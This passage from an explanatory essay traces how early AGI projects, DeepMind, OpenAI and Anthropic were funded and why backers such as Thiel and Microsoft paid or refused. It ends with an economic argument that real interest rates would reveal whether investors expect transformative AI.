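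A donor could also have refused to fund an AGI project out of fear that it would succeed, rather than doubt that it could. In January 2005, before Goertzel joined the institute, Yudkowsky wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". By 2010 Yudkowsky considered Goertzel harmless, but only because he no longer expected Goertzel to succeed.

### DARPA's cognitive programmes

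DARPA spent far more on broad machine cognition than any of these private funders. From 2003 it paid for CALO, an office assistant that was supposed to learn from its user and handle unexpected problems as well as routine tasks. SRI International led researchers at more than twenty institutions. Estimates usually put the total cost at about $150 million. Some of the work led to Siri, the voice assistant that Apple bought in 2010.

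CALO had to combine many abilities, but its purpose was to help people with meetings and email. DARPA came closer to funding AGI in 2005 with Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures, a programme to design systems that would reproduce human intelligence using ideas from psychology and neuroscience. After a design phase of about a year, DARPA cancelled the second phase, in which the researchers would have built the systems, reportedly because it thought the plan was too ambitious.

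The same agency, in its enthusiasm for "cognitive" computing, therefore fully funded the assistant but not the attempt at human-like intelligence. Doubt seems to have affected the choice of goal more than the total funding.

### The argument about venture capital

In November 2007, members of a mailing list for AGI researchers argued about whether they could expect venture capital. Richard Loosemore, who had his own AGI design, said most venture capitalists wanted technology already known to be feasible. No AGI project could offer this, because nobody could be sure that a design would produce general intelligence until it was complete. Loosemore thought even a prototype was infeasible. Venture capitalists who wanted AGI would have to accept a project with its last research step unfinished.

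J. Andrew Rogers, a software engineer familiar with start-up finance, replied that investors aimed to make money and had no duty to solve AGI. Angel investors could accept "objectively crap odds", but a venture fund's investors could sue its managers for neglecting due diligence, the checks an investor makes before investing. Rogers also argued that careful investors were better for a company, because someone who invests on a whim can interfere just as impulsively.

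Rogers did not accept that a prototype was impossible. He said that anyone who understood AGI well enough to prove this impossible would understand it well enough to build one. He advised AGI researchers to solve an easier problem, sell the solution and fund their research with the proceeds. He told Loosemore that a founder, however sure of a project, had to convince other people that it was viable.

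Rogers was right about a fund manager's obligations, but under the break-even rule, long odds alone need not stop a venture fund from investing. Loosemore's admission that there would be nothing to show along the way was more damaging, because without a prototype an investor cannot pay in stages and has to risk the whole sum on the researcher's judgement.

The advice to earn the money first was also harder to follow than Rogers made it sound. Webmind had tried it and run out of time, and Voss would soon succeed at it but stop doing AGI research. Less than a year before the financial crisis, Rogers thought raising good money was about as easy as it would ever be, which suggests that a scarcity of capital was not the reason AGI projects lacked investors.

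### What Goertzel said AGI would cost

In 2010, Goertzel estimated that building an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the understanding of a small child, would cost $25 million over five years in the United States, or perhaps $10 million in Brazil or China. He wanted 25 people to work on the AI, its infrastructure, and a robot and a virtual world for it to inhabit, and eight more for administration, testing, documentation and management. At $130,000 each, the 33 staff would cost $4.3 million a year, or $5 million with computers and an office. He said the work might take as little as three years or as many as eight, and he expected the toddler to develop into something much more capable.

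Goertzel had spoken to a number of people who could afford to fund an AGI project. He said many were interested, but if they consulted an AI expert at their local university, the expert would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. A poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop partly supports him. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 41% of the academics polled thought computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

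Under the break-even rule, a venture fund that required a 30% annual return should have paid the $25 million for a 2% chance of a $10 billion prize after eight years. But an AI with a toddler's abilities would not yet have been a product. If it had taken another ten years after a five-year project to make something worth $10 billion, the fund would have needed about a 13% chance of success.

Investors had little basis for choosing even between those figures. They could not judge the design from a few conference papers, and Goertzel accepted that he could not expect them to read a 900-page book. He also had competitors who were just as confident. When Webmind closed, one of its engineers went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine alone, which he said would take three months. Goertzel concluded that he needed a demonstration as startling as the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, but he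 could not see how to produce one without the money it was supposed to attract.

### Would more money have helped?

AGI researchers doubted that large sums would bring AGI much sooner. In March 2009, Goertzel and his co-authors questioned 21 people at AGI-09, the field's conference in Washington. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students, and most of the others worked at companies or independent research organisations. They estimated when AI would pass a Turing test (hold a conversation well enough to pass as human), do the schoolwork of an eight- or nine-year-old, produce science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass people. They then gave new dates assuming that AGI research would receive $100 billion a year.

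In a survey of people at the AGI-09 conference, the median answers gave a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic. When respondents were asked to assume extra funding, their dates moved by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some versions of that question gave the amount as $1 billion.

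Respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people. Some feared that a large influx of money would turn scholars into administrators or let a dominant school suppress its rivals. Several recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which had backed a single approach and failed. Respondents preferred modest grants for many groups. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) likewise found that scepticism was greatest about funding that was concentrated on a few approaches.

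These answers went against the respondents' financial interest, so they were probably sincere. They are also consistent with Goertzel's request for $25 million, because researchers can need a little more money without being able to use four thousand times as much.

The respondents to the 2009 survey underestimated what money could do. The general systems of 2026 came from spending enormous sums on training one kind of model, which is close to the crash programme that several respondents advised against. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that GPT-4.5 passed as human in 73% of five-minute conversations, 15 years before the survey's median date. Respondents who asked, however, had been encouraged to imagine a harder, one-hour test. The respondents may still have been right about 2009, when nobody knew how to turn $100 billion into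 intelligence. Most of them favoured designs that combined many techniques, and a crash programme run on their advice might have spent the money on those.

### What happened when the money came

In December 2017 Goertzel's new organisation, SingularityNET, raised about $36 million in roughly a minute by selling digital tokens called AGI. The tokens were a currency for an online marketplace in which AI programs would sell services to people and to one another, and did not include shares in the organisation. Many buyers presumably hoped to resell them at a higher price. The sale took place at the height of a cryptocurrency boom and, as with Webmind, people buying during a bubble provided money that cautious investors would not.

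| Date | Forecast by Goertzel or his company | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Webmind's engine complete in mid-2002 | The company closed first |
| 2006 | Ten years to the "Singularity", a runaway advance led by superhuman machines, "if we really, really try" | It had not happened by 2016 |
| 2010 | An AGI toddler about five years after getting $25 million | No toddler by late 2026, nine years after the token sale |
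| 2024 | Human-level AGI in three to eight years | Open until 2032 |

The sale raised more than the 2010 plan required, even after adjusting for inflation. But OpenCog got only part of the money, because SingularityNET also had to build a marketplace and support several other projects, so the sale did not fully test the plan. OpenCog's developers later decided to rewrite the system from scratch under the name Hyperon. None of the leading general systems of 2026 was developed from OpenCog.

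Forecasts like "five years after somebody pays" are hard to refute, since the forecaster can always blame a delay on a shortage of money. Another way to check them is to compare Goertzel's own estimates of progress. In 2001 he thought the machine was three-quarters finished, but in 2010 he estimated that about 40% of what he called the same basic design had been implemented. By then the team had learned how much was missing. Webmind had also had 45 researchers, more than the whole staff of the 2010 plan, although it did not have that many for five years.

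Numenta is a second case where money was probably not the main obstacle. AIwire (2025) reports that after two decades Numenta turned to improving deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind today's leading models. It moved its attempt at "an entirely new form of AI" into a non-profit organisation with a director and seven other full-time employees. Hawkins had wealth, patience and a good reputation throughout, and doubtful investors did not stop him from trying his ideas, which may yet succeed.

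### Neural networks in Canada

Deep learning was also unfashionable in the early 2000s. Most machine learning researchers preferred methods with tidier mathematics, and many considered neural networks a dead end. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) approved a programme on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, with members including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. CIFAR uses public and private money to support groups of scholars working on long-term questions.

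CIFAR contributed a small amount, probably a few hundred thousand dollars a year, mostly for meetings and collaboration. Universities already paid the members' salaries. The programme let researchers with an unpopular idea compare results and train students who might otherwise have chosen a safer subject. When the organisers of the main neural network conference turned down a workshop on deep learning in 2007, the group held its own nearby with CIFAR's support.

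In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train neural networks with many layers, one layer at a time. Six years later Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network in ImageNet, a contest in recognising what photographs show. Its error rate was 15%, against 26% for the best rival. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games.

Neural networks had an advantage over Webmind and OpenCog because a small network could read handwritten digits, and anyone could measure whether a new version made fewer mistakes. Researchers could therefore show progress every year for very little money, without persuading anyone that it would lead to AGI. CIFAR was backing good scientists with an interesting problem. It also backed many other groups, and people remember the neural network group because it succeeded, so the case does not prove that funders of unfashionable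 research usually choose well.

Of the doubts in this period, doubt about neural networks as a method is the most likely to have starved a workable idea of money. It is hard to say how long this delayed progress. Convenient tools for running general programs on graphics cards arrived only in 2007, and the ImageNet photographs in 2009. More money in 2004 could not have bought the speed of later cards, but it could have paid for a large set of labelled pictures and more students, which might have brought the breakthrough forward by a few years. Some researchers may also have given up on good ideas before anyone heard of them.

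### Right about a design, wrong about AGI

Anyone who examined Webmind's engine in 2001 and declined to invest because it was far too slow to teach judged the design soundly. The belief that human-level AI was centuries away was a much worse reason to decline. AGI has not arrived by most definitions, but "centuries" looks like a bad estimate now that a general system can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

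The two investors would have lost nothing by refusing Webmind, and the difference between their reasons would have mattered only when a better project came along. The first would have asked to see what the new project could do, while the second would have rejected it too, as would anyone who had concluded from Webmind's failure that AGI was a subject for cranks. Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind and later suggested the name AGI, helped to start DeepMind in 2010. Peter Thiel, who had been giving money to the Singularity Institute for years, was among DeepMind's first investors.

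## Who paid for DeepMind and OpenAI before ChatGPT

DeepMind and OpenAI both began with money from a few people who took AGI seriously, and both soon needed far more than those people would give. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Share registers, interviews and a lawsuit now show much of what these funders believed when they paid, and why Microsoft at first refused.

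### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to "solve intelligence" by combining neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They had no product in mind. A prominent AI researcher called the plan "just nonsense", according to Blockworks' article *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which is based on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*.

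Even investors who liked DeepMind's plan had reason not to fund it. At an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that in 2010 DeepMind was clearly more than a decade away from its first AI product, longer than most venture funds could wait.

Hassabis therefore looked for someone who already cared about AGI. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for 1843 magazine, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco because Peter Thiel funded it. According to a *Book Review* on the Millicosm blog, Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel also played chess well, so Hassabis first talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight and did not mention the company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day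 to hear the pitch.

Thiel already believed that AGI mattered. At the 2009 summit he had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. His main objection was that DeepMind was based in London. Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley.

DeepMind had few other backers. The angel investor David Gammon agreed to invest only if the founders could also convince his wife and three sons, the youngest of whom was in middle school. The family voted unanimously in favour. Hassabis found the exercise undignified but said he couldn't have got DeepMind off the ground without Gammon. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype, invested later. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, as he explained in a comment on *DeepMind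 was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, correcting the claim sometimes made that he was an original investor.

### The price of half a company

Mallaby's book says that Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind in December 2010. Hodson had earlier reported that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. The accounts agree, because £1.4 million was worth about $2.2 million at the time.

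The size of Founders Fund's stake is more confusing. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* calculated from a company filing that the fund held just over a quarter of the shares when Google bought DeepMind. This figure is also compatible with Mallaby's account, since DeepMind issued new shares to later investors, which reduced earlier shareholders' percentages.

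| Shareholder in January 2014 | Shares | Percentage | Value if Google paid $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
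| Everyone else | 6,358,011 | 38.8% | $252 million |

Reported prices range from about $600 million to $658 million. Founders Fund owned more than any one founder but, contrary to what Pulse's article suggests, slightly less than the three founders together.

The first round valued the whole of DeepMind at about $5 million. Leaving aside any money Founders Fund added later, an investor who required a 30% annual return would have needed only about a 3% chance of the eventual sale to justify that price. Thiel could have been much more confident than that and still paid no more, because nobody else was making an offer. Other people's doubt kept the price low, which benefited him. Mallaby called the sum "derisively small" and said the founders had no plan B.

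If a second serious bidder had halved the stake that Founders Fund received for its money, about $89 million of the sale price would have gone to the founders and other early shareholders instead. This estimate assumes that all of Founders Fund's 27% came from the first round.

The founders kept more control than these percentages suggest. Luke Nosek represented Founders Fund on the board, but a DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that the founders always had a majority. The founders also stayed in London.

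### Atari games and a missing $10 million

Ben Goertzel had wanted a demonstration that would startle investors, and DeepMind built one around old video games. By 2013 it was teaching programs to play Atari games such as Pong and Space Invaders using only the screen pixels and the score. The games were a good scientific test because they were closed worlds with a clear measure of success. They also appealed to potential investors, who, as Mallaby points out, had grown up playing them.

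DeepMind's program was less general than the demonstration made it look. It had mastered Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a bat, but Hodson notes that it would have failed if the bat had been even slightly higher on the screen. Investors who saw it play learned that DeepMind could make a program teach itself a game, but little about how close the company was to AGI.

DeepMind hoped to raise $65 million in its third round. The deal was nearly complete when Founders Fund withdrew a promised $10 million. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, and DeepMind came close to missing its payroll.

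Accounts differ on why Thiel's firm lost interest. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby agreed that Thiel's partners had turned against the investment and wanted to know where the product was. A review of *The Infinity Machine* on the forum LessWrong instead says that by late 2012 Thiel considered DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. Both explanations are closer to doubt about returns, and neither requires anyone at the firm to have become more pessimistic about AGI.

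### The sale to Google

Google first approached DeepMind through an email from Alan Eustace, an executive whom co-founder Larry Page had asked to assemble AI teams. Page later told Hassabis that he could spend his career trying to build a company like Google or use Google's resources to build AGI. Hassabis was tired of what he called "inane conversations" with investors and found this persuasive.

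Hassabis had other offers for DeepMind. Facebook would have paid more, according to the LessWrong review. Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg over dinner by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as excited about those as he was about AI, and Hassabis concluded that he did not see why AI was special. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but he did not have the computers it needed.

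It is unclear how badly DeepMind needed to sell. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games, which seems to conflict with its having nearly missed payroll. The third funding round may explain the difference, since DeepMind would have been short of money before the round closed and comfortable afterwards. Even so, it could not have raised what Google later spent. In 2017 DeepMind's staff cost £200 million, 100 times the £2 million it raised at the start, and it lost £282 million in total.

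The founders tried to keep some independence as a condition of the sale. DeepMind would stay in London as a separate unit, and a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would give an ethics board control of any AGI it built. Hodson's source for the contract was an anonymous person familiar with the deal, and the board's membership was secret, so outsiders could not tell how much protection the arrangement gave. In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind's health division into its own, apparently with little warning.

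Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reports that Hassabis and Suleyman later tried to leave Google. They got LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent, and their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, but Google kept DeepMind. Although Hassabis had given up the right to leave, his scientists gained years of research without much pressure to earn money, including the four years of work that led to AlphaFold's success in 2020.

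### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. After months of discussion, they had decided that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, according to the undisputed facts in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling in Musk's later lawsuit. They therefore believed in AGI and feared a rival, Google, whose AGI laboratory was DeepMind.

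OpenAI announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. They included Musk, Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Thiel, Amazon's cloud computing business and the Indian technology company Infosys. Tax filings show that the non-profit had received $133.2 million in donations, about 13% of the pledge, by the end of 2021. At least one of the named donors, YC Research, gave nothing. The backers had not necessarily broken their word, because OpenAI had also said in the announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

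Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, more than a quarter of all the donations it received. His donations included $5 million every three months from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that AGI would take more capital than they could raise from donors. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, with Tesla "as its cash cow". They also disagreed about who would run it. In September Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup". He ended his quarterly payments and left the board in February 2018, though he kept paying its rent until 2020.

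OpenAI may have changed its structure for reasons besides needing money for computers. In private notes that autumn, Brockman wondered what would get him to $1 billion and wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". However, private notes can mix passing thoughts with real plans, and OpenAI accuses Musk of misrepresenting the written record in his lawsuit.

### Microsoft's refusal

Musk sued OpenAI, and later Microsoft, for allegedly betraying the non-profit's mission. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims in May 2026 after an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether he was right. The case made public hundreds of pages of Microsoft's internal correspondence. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, warns that they are a partial record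 selected to support Musk's case. The executives wrote the emails to one another years before the lawsuit, so they are good evidence of what the writers thought. They are weaker evidence of what Microsoft as a whole thought, because Musk's lawyers had no reason to include emails from colleagues whose disagreement didn't help his case.

Microsoft's early support for OpenAI was a form of advertising. When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saw in 2015 that Amazon was one of OpenAI's donors, he asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft. In 2016 Microsoft won OpenAI over by selling it $60 million of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for $10 million. Microsoft's executives hoped the deal would improve Azure's reputation and attract developers. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that they expected to lose $15 million over three years, and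 that OpenAI used up the computing in half that time.

In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a professional player at the video game Dota 2. Altman then asked Nadella for help with the full five-a-side game. He said it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI" and would need about $300 million of computing at list prices, of which OpenAI could pay only a little.

Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, liked the publicity that Altman and Musk could bring but wouldn't "take a complete bath" for it. He calculated that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract, which made it "a non-starter". Altman then asked for less and offered to share OpenAI's technology with Microsoft's Xbox games business. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to pay the extra $35 million to $50 million. OpenAI took the Dota 2 project to Google.

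Microsoft's executives discussed OpenAI again in January 2018. Nadella had heard that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams, but complained that Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount and learning nothing from it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". Harry Shum, who ran AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had also seen no immediate breakthrough.

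The case against funding OpenAI also included complaints that did not depend on doubt about AGI. Scott objected that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the graphics chips that AI programs run on. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, wanted AI to extend people's abilities but suspected that OpenAI was trying to show how AI could crush them.

Several Microsoft executives were nevertheless afraid to let OpenAI go. Scott worried that it would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Azure on the way out. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes Zander's worst case, in which OpenAI would also "land with some big new innovation" and share it with a competitor. But these fears did not yet persuade Microsoft's executives to pay for what OpenAI wanted.

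Scott was right about AGI, since by most definitions nobody built it in the next several years, but he soon admitted that he had misjudged OpenAI's value to Microsoft.

### Why Microsoft changed its mind

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors but would limit their profits. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and other backers wanted a financial return and were unwilling to donate billions of dollars. Altman told Musk that "Reid and Vinod" (Reid Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla) had led the first round.

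That June, Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, in an email reproduced in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Internal Tech Emails, 2024). He had been dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain (another Google laboratory) while they were competing to produce the best "game-playing stunt". "That was a mistake," he wrote. The laboratories had since used the computing systems they built for games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft, he became "very, very worried". The email first became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, so this evidence of his fear does not depend on which exhibits Musk chose.

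Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this". Gates disagreed. Nadella later testified that Gates wanted Microsoft "to just do our own", which was an objection to buying AI from OpenAI rather than to spending money on AI. Nadella and Scott decided to invest because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches.

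Fear of competitors does not fully explain Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, because its executives had feared losing OpenAI to Amazon in 2018 and had still refused. By 2019 the threat was larger, since Microsoft's ability to build a whole class of software was at risk. Scott and Nadella also now had confidence in OpenAI's method, and OpenAI had a company in which Microsoft could buy a share. None of these reasons required them to expect AGI soon. When the companies announced the investment, Altman called AGI potentially the most important technological development in human history, but Scott was worried about who could train the better language model.

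Hood's reasoning depended even less on AGI. She noted that the limit on Microsoft's profit from the investment was "larger than 90% of public companies", so she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make its real money by selling computing to OpenAI. Under the break-even rule, OpenAI's spending on Azure was a by-product valuable enough to justify the investment on its own.

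### What Microsoft received for its money

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. It became OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing and got the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model's code to the public. Microsoft could also veto major decisions by OpenAI LP, such as a merger or a change of structure, because these needed the approval of a majority of investors, weighted by how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. The other investors had therefore put in less than $200 million in total.

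Microsoft never had a voting seat on OpenAI's board, but OpenAI still needed Microsoft's consent to replace its capped-profit structure in 2025.

Relative to the sum invested, the limit on profit was much tighter in 2021 than in 2019, and in 2023 it started at the same multiple as in 2021:

| Agreement | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
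| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 | 6 |

These multiples are a rough measure of doubt. Suppose Microsoft wanted a 10% annual return, expected to wait ten years and counted only its share of the profits. It would have needed a 13% chance of receiving the full amount at a multiple of 20, and a 43% chance at a multiple of 6. The measure is rough because Microsoft may have accepted the lower multiple after growing more confident, or because it cared more about cloud sales and access to the models.

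The three limits add up to $92 billion. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that, GeekWire reported, projected a $92 billion return on $13 billion. That was the most Microsoft could have received under the limits at that date, so the figure was probably a ceiling and not a prediction. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. He also described OpenAI as a laboratory that no one else would fund, although Hoffman and Khosla had also funded it. His description suited Microsoft's defence.

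By the 2021 negotiations, OpenAI was promising quick profits. Altman told Microsoft's team in February that he wanted to "make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022 the goal mentioned most inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, according to notes that Mira Murati, then a vice president, made at the time. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed OpenAI to reach it to justify a further investment of up to $10 billion. This was staged financing based on sales, so a laboratory could qualify without getting any closer to AGI, or fail to qualify despite a major scientific advance. OpenAI hired more salespeople and built up its services for businesses.

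By April 2022, Nadella's fears had changed too. While preparing the larger investment, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on a young Microsoft for its personal computers' operating system, and Microsoft later overtook it. He testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without one. Negotiations over the $10 billion began that summer, months before ChatGPT was released.

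### Anthropic's first rounds

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Blockworks, they left because they worried that investors' demands were undermining OpenAI's focus on safety, although Amodei has denied leaving because of the Microsoft deal.

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a former DeepMind investor who had funded research on the dangers of AI for years. In April 2022 it raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was also a prominent donor to work on AI risk. FTX collapsed seven months later. The Financial Times' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* reports that Hassabis was also an early backer, although Anthropic competes directly with his own laboratory.

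Anthropic raised these sums before it released its first Claude model. The contrast with DeepMind's £2 million is due in large part to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that investors could try for themselves by 2021. The cryptocurrency boom, which had paid for Goertzel's work in 2017, also contributed.

### Believers, rivals and control

The earliest money came mostly from the very few people who already believed in AGI. Musk and Thiel both invested in DeepMind and were listed as OpenAI donors. Tallinn backed DeepMind and Anthropic. Hoffman gave to OpenAI's non-profit, helped lead the first investment in its for-profit arm, and pledged money to make DeepMind independent of Google. These backers allowed a laboratory to survive almost universal doubt, but because there were so few of them, it was very vulnerable if one lost interest, as DeepMind found when Founders Fund withdrew and OpenAI found when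 Musk stopped paying.

There were exceptions. Gammon's family seems to have had no settled view of AGI. And in 2016 Microsoft gave OpenAI a discount worth $50 million at list prices, which was more than Musk donated in total, although it cost Microsoft much less.

The pattern could also partly reflect which laboratories survived. Most of Webmind's first investors did not share Goertzel's beliefs, and people know this only because he wrote a long account of the company. Failed AGI projects have usually not had biographies or lawsuits to document who funded them and why, so nobody can say how many also had a devoted believer behind them.

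Microsoft is the only clear case of a company that doubted AGI was near and paid anyway because it feared its rivals. Google does not fit this pattern, because Page had his own interest in AI. His father had studied neural networks, and Page once said that he built Google solely to found an AI company. Hassabis used Facebook's interest in DeepMind to put pressure on Google, which may have made it move faster, but Page would have wanted DeepMind anyway. Anthropic's $580 million round does not fit either, because the money came mainly from an investor who believed AGI was near.

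Every major funder affected how its laboratory was run, though not in proportion to the share it owned. Founders Fund bought nearly half of DeepMind and left DeepMind's founders in charge. Musk owned no part of OpenAI, but his threat to stop donating made the others promise to keep it a non-profit. Google took away DeepMind's independence but largely left its research alone, at least until 2019. Microsoft got a veto over OpenAI's structure, and its revenue target changed whom OpenAI hired. Much less is publicly known about what Anthropic's early investors asked for.

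It is harder to show that funders chose the research. DeepMind's Atari project suited investors, but Hassabis had been designing and playing games since childhood and would probably have used games anyway. OpenAI began working on large language models before Microsoft invested, when Microsoft's executives still thought of the company as a laboratory that played Dota 2. Nadella and Scott gave those models as their reason for choosing OpenAI, and Microsoft's money then paid for much larger ones.

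## Whether interest rates and share prices show a belief in AGI

Emails and share registers show what a few backers of DeepMind and OpenAI believed. Most investors leave no such record, but their trades affect prices, and some economists have tried to infer from those prices whether investors expect AGI. The most developed attempt uses interest rates on government bonds.

### Why people who expect AGI would save less

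Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 post that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) should rise well before the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They considered two versions of it, one that raises economic growth to 30% a year and one that kills everyone.

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, because they need the money more now than they will later. People who expect to die soon have no reason to save at all. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

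r = ρ + δ + θg

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting a year.
- δ is the yearly chance of extinction.
- θ is aversion to uneven consumption. If θ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar. If θ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

The rule comes from asking when someone would be indifferent between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year. The loan pays back 1 + r. The lender is alive to spend it with probability 1 − δ, values it less by a factor of 1 + ρ because of the wait, and values it less by a factor of (1 + g)^θ because of being richer by then. The lender is indifferent when:

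(1 + r) × (1 − δ) = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ

When all the numbers are small, this is almost the same as the Ramsey rule. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Suppose people see a 10% chance of 30% growth and otherwise expect 2%. Expected growth is then 4.8%, and the simple rule adds 2.8 points to the interest rate. This is slightly too much, because an extra dollar is worth more to people if the boom doesn't happen, so they give that case more weight when deciding how much to save. On average, next year's dollar is worth 0.1/1.30 + 0.9/1.02, or about 0.959, of today's. Certain growth of about 4.2% would give the same value, so the rate rises by about 2.2 points.

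A 10% chance of extinction within the year would add about 10 percentage points to interest rates, far more than the same chance of a boom. Over long periods, extinction and a boom have similar effects. After ten years of growth of 30% a year, people would consume 14 times as much, and an extra dollar would be worth only 7% of what it is worth today, close to the zero it would be worth after extinction.

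### What rates suggested in 2023

Chow and colleagues later turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which tests whether expected growth and real rates move together. They compared ten-year real rates with professional growth forecasts, using survey data from 89 countries. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of expected growth. In a larger group, for which they estimated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary interest rates, the difference was about 0.2 points.

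Chow and colleagues put more trust in changes over time, which are less affected by errors in measuring the level of rates. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates or cruder estimates of inflation, had often found a weak or even negative link. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. Chow and colleagues also dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, because the data around them were noisy. Applying the result to a jump of 28 points is therefore a very long extrapolation.

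The evidence on the risk of extinction was only indirect and came from people whose own life expectancy had changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

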